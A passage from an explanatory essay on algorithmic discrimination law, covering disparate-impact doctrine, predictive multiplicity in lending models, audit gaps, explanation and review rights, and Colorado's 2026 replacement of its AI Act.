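| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense, but five justices disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual", so the state could not answer Teal's claim by pointing to its generous treatment of other Black candidates. The ruling required the state to show that the test measured skills needed for the job, but did not find the test unlawful.

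Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, replied that employees who bring a disparate-impact claim infer harm to a person from a statistic about a group, so those who relied on the group's pass rate could not stop the state from citing the group's promotion rate. He also feared that governments with little money to validate their tests would resort to quotas. Powell was right that the proof relies on group figures, but his rule would have made Teal's claim depend on how the state treated 11 other people.

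Powell also pointed out that, under the majority's reasoning, an employer can stop using a test as a pass-fail barrier and fold the score into one overall decision. Plaintiffs can then challenge that decision only if the overall results are uneven across groups. A hiring model combines dozens of variables this way. *Teal* protects applicants whom a résumé filter rejects before the interview, but it may not help them if a single formula weighs the same facts together.

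Under the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, federal agencies normally take no action over one step of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. A person rejected at that step can still sue.

### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Even a single-step decision with balanced results can treat individuals arbitrarily. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models, and eight people apply for loans:

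| Applicant | Group | Would repay | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| 2 | A | Yes | Approve | Reject |
| 3 | A | Yes | Reject | Approve |
| 4 | A | No | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | B | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | B | Yes | Approve | Reject |
| 7 | B | Yes | Reject | Approve |
| 8 | B | No | Reject | Reject |

Each model approves two of the four people in each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Each model is wrong about one applicant in four. But the models disagree about applicants 2, 3, 6 and 7, all of whom would repay, so the bank will deny loans to two of them whichever model it picks.

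Models that perform about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set, can give different answers about the same person. This disagreement is called predictive multiplicity. Two models that give yes-or-no answers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants can disagree about at most 40%. They disagree about 32% if their mistakes are independent, and never disagree if they make the same mistakes.

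Recent work suggests that equally good models often disagree far less than a worst-case calculation implies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending after release from prison, concludes that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. However, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that relying on any single model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training. Neither study gives a rate for lending, so a bank would have to measure its own models.

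*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several ways to measure how consistent a decision is for one person. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and the bank then trains ten other models that are just as accurate. Seven reject her and three approve her. Discrepancy is the share of the ten that conflict with the bank's model, which is 0.3. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs among the ten that conflict with each other, which is 21 of 45, or 0.47. If all ten had rejected her, both figures would be zero.

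*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests that providers of AI systems report this kind of conflict alongside accuracy. A bank could use the reported figure to decide which applications to send to a loan officer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead describes correcting the models so that they disagree less, with some loss of accuracy.

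A search for a less discriminatory algorithm also changes who gets a loan. In the earlier example, the fairer model raised Black approvals from 35% to 41% and lowered white approvals from 50% to 48%. At least 2 in 100 white applicants therefore lost a loan that the first model would have given them. The number of people of either race whose result changed could be much larger, because the approval rates reflect only the net change.

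### When many firms use the same model

Disagreement between lenders helps applicants, because a person whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about 3 in 10,000 creditworthy people are refused by all five. If all five buy the same model, 2,000 in 10,000 are refused by all five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the lenders one by one would see no difference. Real lenders fall between these cases, because they use different models but much the same credit records.

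Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, is suing the hiring software company Workday for discrimination. He says that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating, and Mobley has not proved his claims. But in 2024 a federal judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. If courts accept that theory, rejected applicants could sue the vendor instead of bringing a separate case against each employer.

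### People whom output rules miss

Approval rates cannot reveal an error in one person's record. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed his name as a match for one on a government list of suspected terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez's wife bought the car instead. One refusal would barely change the dealer's approval rates for any group. Testing the trained model on a standard file of applicants would not have caught the mistake either, because the error was in Ramirez's record.

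Regulators also overlook groups that nobody measures. New York City's audits of hiring tools do not cover disability, which is hard to audit because it takes so many forms. An interview tool that scores fluency may penalize people who stammer, yet an employer may see only one such applicant a year. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids unjustified tests that screen out "an individual with a disability", so the applicant needs no group statistics.

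Checking outcomes one trait at a time can miss harm to people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a loan, and the lender approves 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 60 white women. The approval rate is 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, but Black women are only two-thirds as likely as white women to get a loan. A regulator can look for this by checking more combinations, as New York City does, but the groups soon become too small to compare reliably. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, two age bands and disability status make 56 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average about 18 per group.

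A gap in approval rates can take months to detect. If a lender approves 50% of white and 35% of Black applicants, a regulator needs about 170 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. A lender with ten Black applicants a month would take 17 months to make that many decisions. By then it would have rejected about 25 more Black applicants than it would have at the white approval rate.

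### People whom input and design-process rules miss

A lender can obey an input ban and still hurt someone by using a permitted variable. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated a complaint that Goldman Sachs had given a husband and wife unequal credit lines. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants for the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs issued, and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share all their money can have very different credit histories, for instance because one of them has only ever used the other's card, and lenders may lawfully rely on those histories. Neither the ban on using sex nor a comparison of women and men with similar credit histories would protect a wife in that position. The department criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

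Design-process rules miss people whom a model wrongly rejects by chance. Suppose a bank uses representative data, documents its choices, tests the model and finds that it wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants. If 50,000 creditworthy people apply, the bank turns away 2,000 of them. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank may judge this remaining risk acceptable. It then records the mistakes as an error rate and reviews none of the 2,000 rejections. If the bank had trained the model with a different random seed, it might have accepted some of these people and wrongly rejected others.

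Some people lose out because a variable is banned. Job applicants with no convictions can suffer when employers cannot ask about criminal records. The same happens in the earlier example of a lender that knows only whether applicants went to college. The race-blind model scored all non-graduates at about 24% risk, while the model that used race scored minority non-graduates at 22.5%. If the lender's cutoff were 23%, the ban would deny loans to 80 minority applicants, 62 of whom would have repaid. None of them could find out that the ban was the reason, because the lender would truthfully tell them that they lacked a degree.

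### Reasons, explanations and compensation

Individual rights can help some of these people. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Lenders rarely list more than four, because the official commentary on Regulation B says a longer list is unlikely to help. If the notice cites a late payment on a loan the applicant never took out, she can dispute the record under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These rights work well against a wrong record but poorly against an arbitrary model, because a notice that cites "length of credit history" can be accurate even if most equally good models would have approved her.

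Compensation is harder to get. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue in federal court. It found that the false alerts in the other 6,332 files had caused no concrete harm.

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how a change in her data would have altered the result.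 If Dun & Bradstreet claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the same court has made it harder to avoid the right by having an employee sign off. In December 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. An explanation of this type would help a customer spot an error or learn what to change, but she could not use it to compare herself with other people, so it would seldom reveal discrimination.

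The EU's Product Liability Directive will do little for rejected applicants. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. People can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage or the loss of personal data files. The directive does not compensate for purely financial loss or for discrimination alone, so someone refused a loan or a job cannot claim, though a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

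### Colorado replaces a duty of care with individual rights

Colorado has written both kinds of rule into law. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law requiring companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026). Companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' impact. Businesses objected to the breadth of these duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and legislators postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

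xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) summarizes its argument that the law would force developers to rework their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred. The company relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, its first attempt to strike down a state AI law. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, with the agreement of Colorado's attorney general.

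The legislature then replaced the law before it had ever taken effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments in favor of rights for the person affected. It covers technology that uses personal data to "make, guide or assist" important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs, insurance and health care, provided that the output has more than a trivial influence on the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes what a company must do:

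1. Before the decision, it has to notify people that it uses the technology. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. After an adverse decision, it has to describe in plain language the decision and the part the technology played in it.
3. It has to tell the person how to correct factual errors in the data. Scores, predictions and opinions are not open to correction.
4. It has to let the person ask for a human review.

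The right to review applies only where a review is commercially reasonable, and people cannot sue under the act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the act voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for that other company's discriminatory use of the technology, so a lender cannot shift that cost to its vendor.

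These rights would have helped Ramirez, who could have asked for the false match to be corrected. They would have helped Teal less, because her test score was accurate. She complained that the test excluded Black candidates disproportionately and might not measure ability to do the job. A reviewer could not see either problem from her file alone. The old law's impact assessments might have found the disparity, although the companies carrying them out would have had reasons not to look hard.

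California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgment. They require companies to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company falls outside the rules if a qualified employee analyzes the output and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act would still cover that company, because its software would be assisting the decision. The act also has no exemption for small companies, whereas California's rules cover only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds.

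The attorney general published draft rules for SB 26-189 in August and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind anyone, and asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations urged stronger rules.

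xAI's lawsuit is continuing even though Colorado has replaced the 2024 law it challenged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. StateScoop (2026) reported that the attorney general had told the court he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the rulemaking ended. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended in October. The duties may therefore begin on January 1 before anyone enforces them. xAI mainly objected to the provisions on algorithmic discrimination, which the new act removed, so its case now looks weaker. It could still object that the required notices and explanations compel speech.

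### Whether people use these rights

A right to review helps only people who ask for a review. Americans have long been able to appeal health insurance denials, but KFF, a health-policy research organization, found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers denied in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that people appealed, so more than four in ten appeals succeeded. People may appeal refused loans more often than denied medical claims, or less often, since they can apply to another lender.

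Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them by mistake, and 1% ask for a review. If the wrongly refused ask at that same rate, reviewers will see five of the 500 mistakes. Even if 10% of them ask, reviewers will see only 50, and the other 450 people will not get a second decision. Those who get a review may face a reviewer who defers to the score.

The few reviews could still help other applicants if someone looked for patterns in them. If a lender reversed 20 refusals and 15 of them involved the same credit bureau's records, it would have good reason to recheck every refusal based on that bureau's records. Colorado's attorney general could ask for such figures when investigating a company, but a rejected applicant would see only the outcome of her own review.
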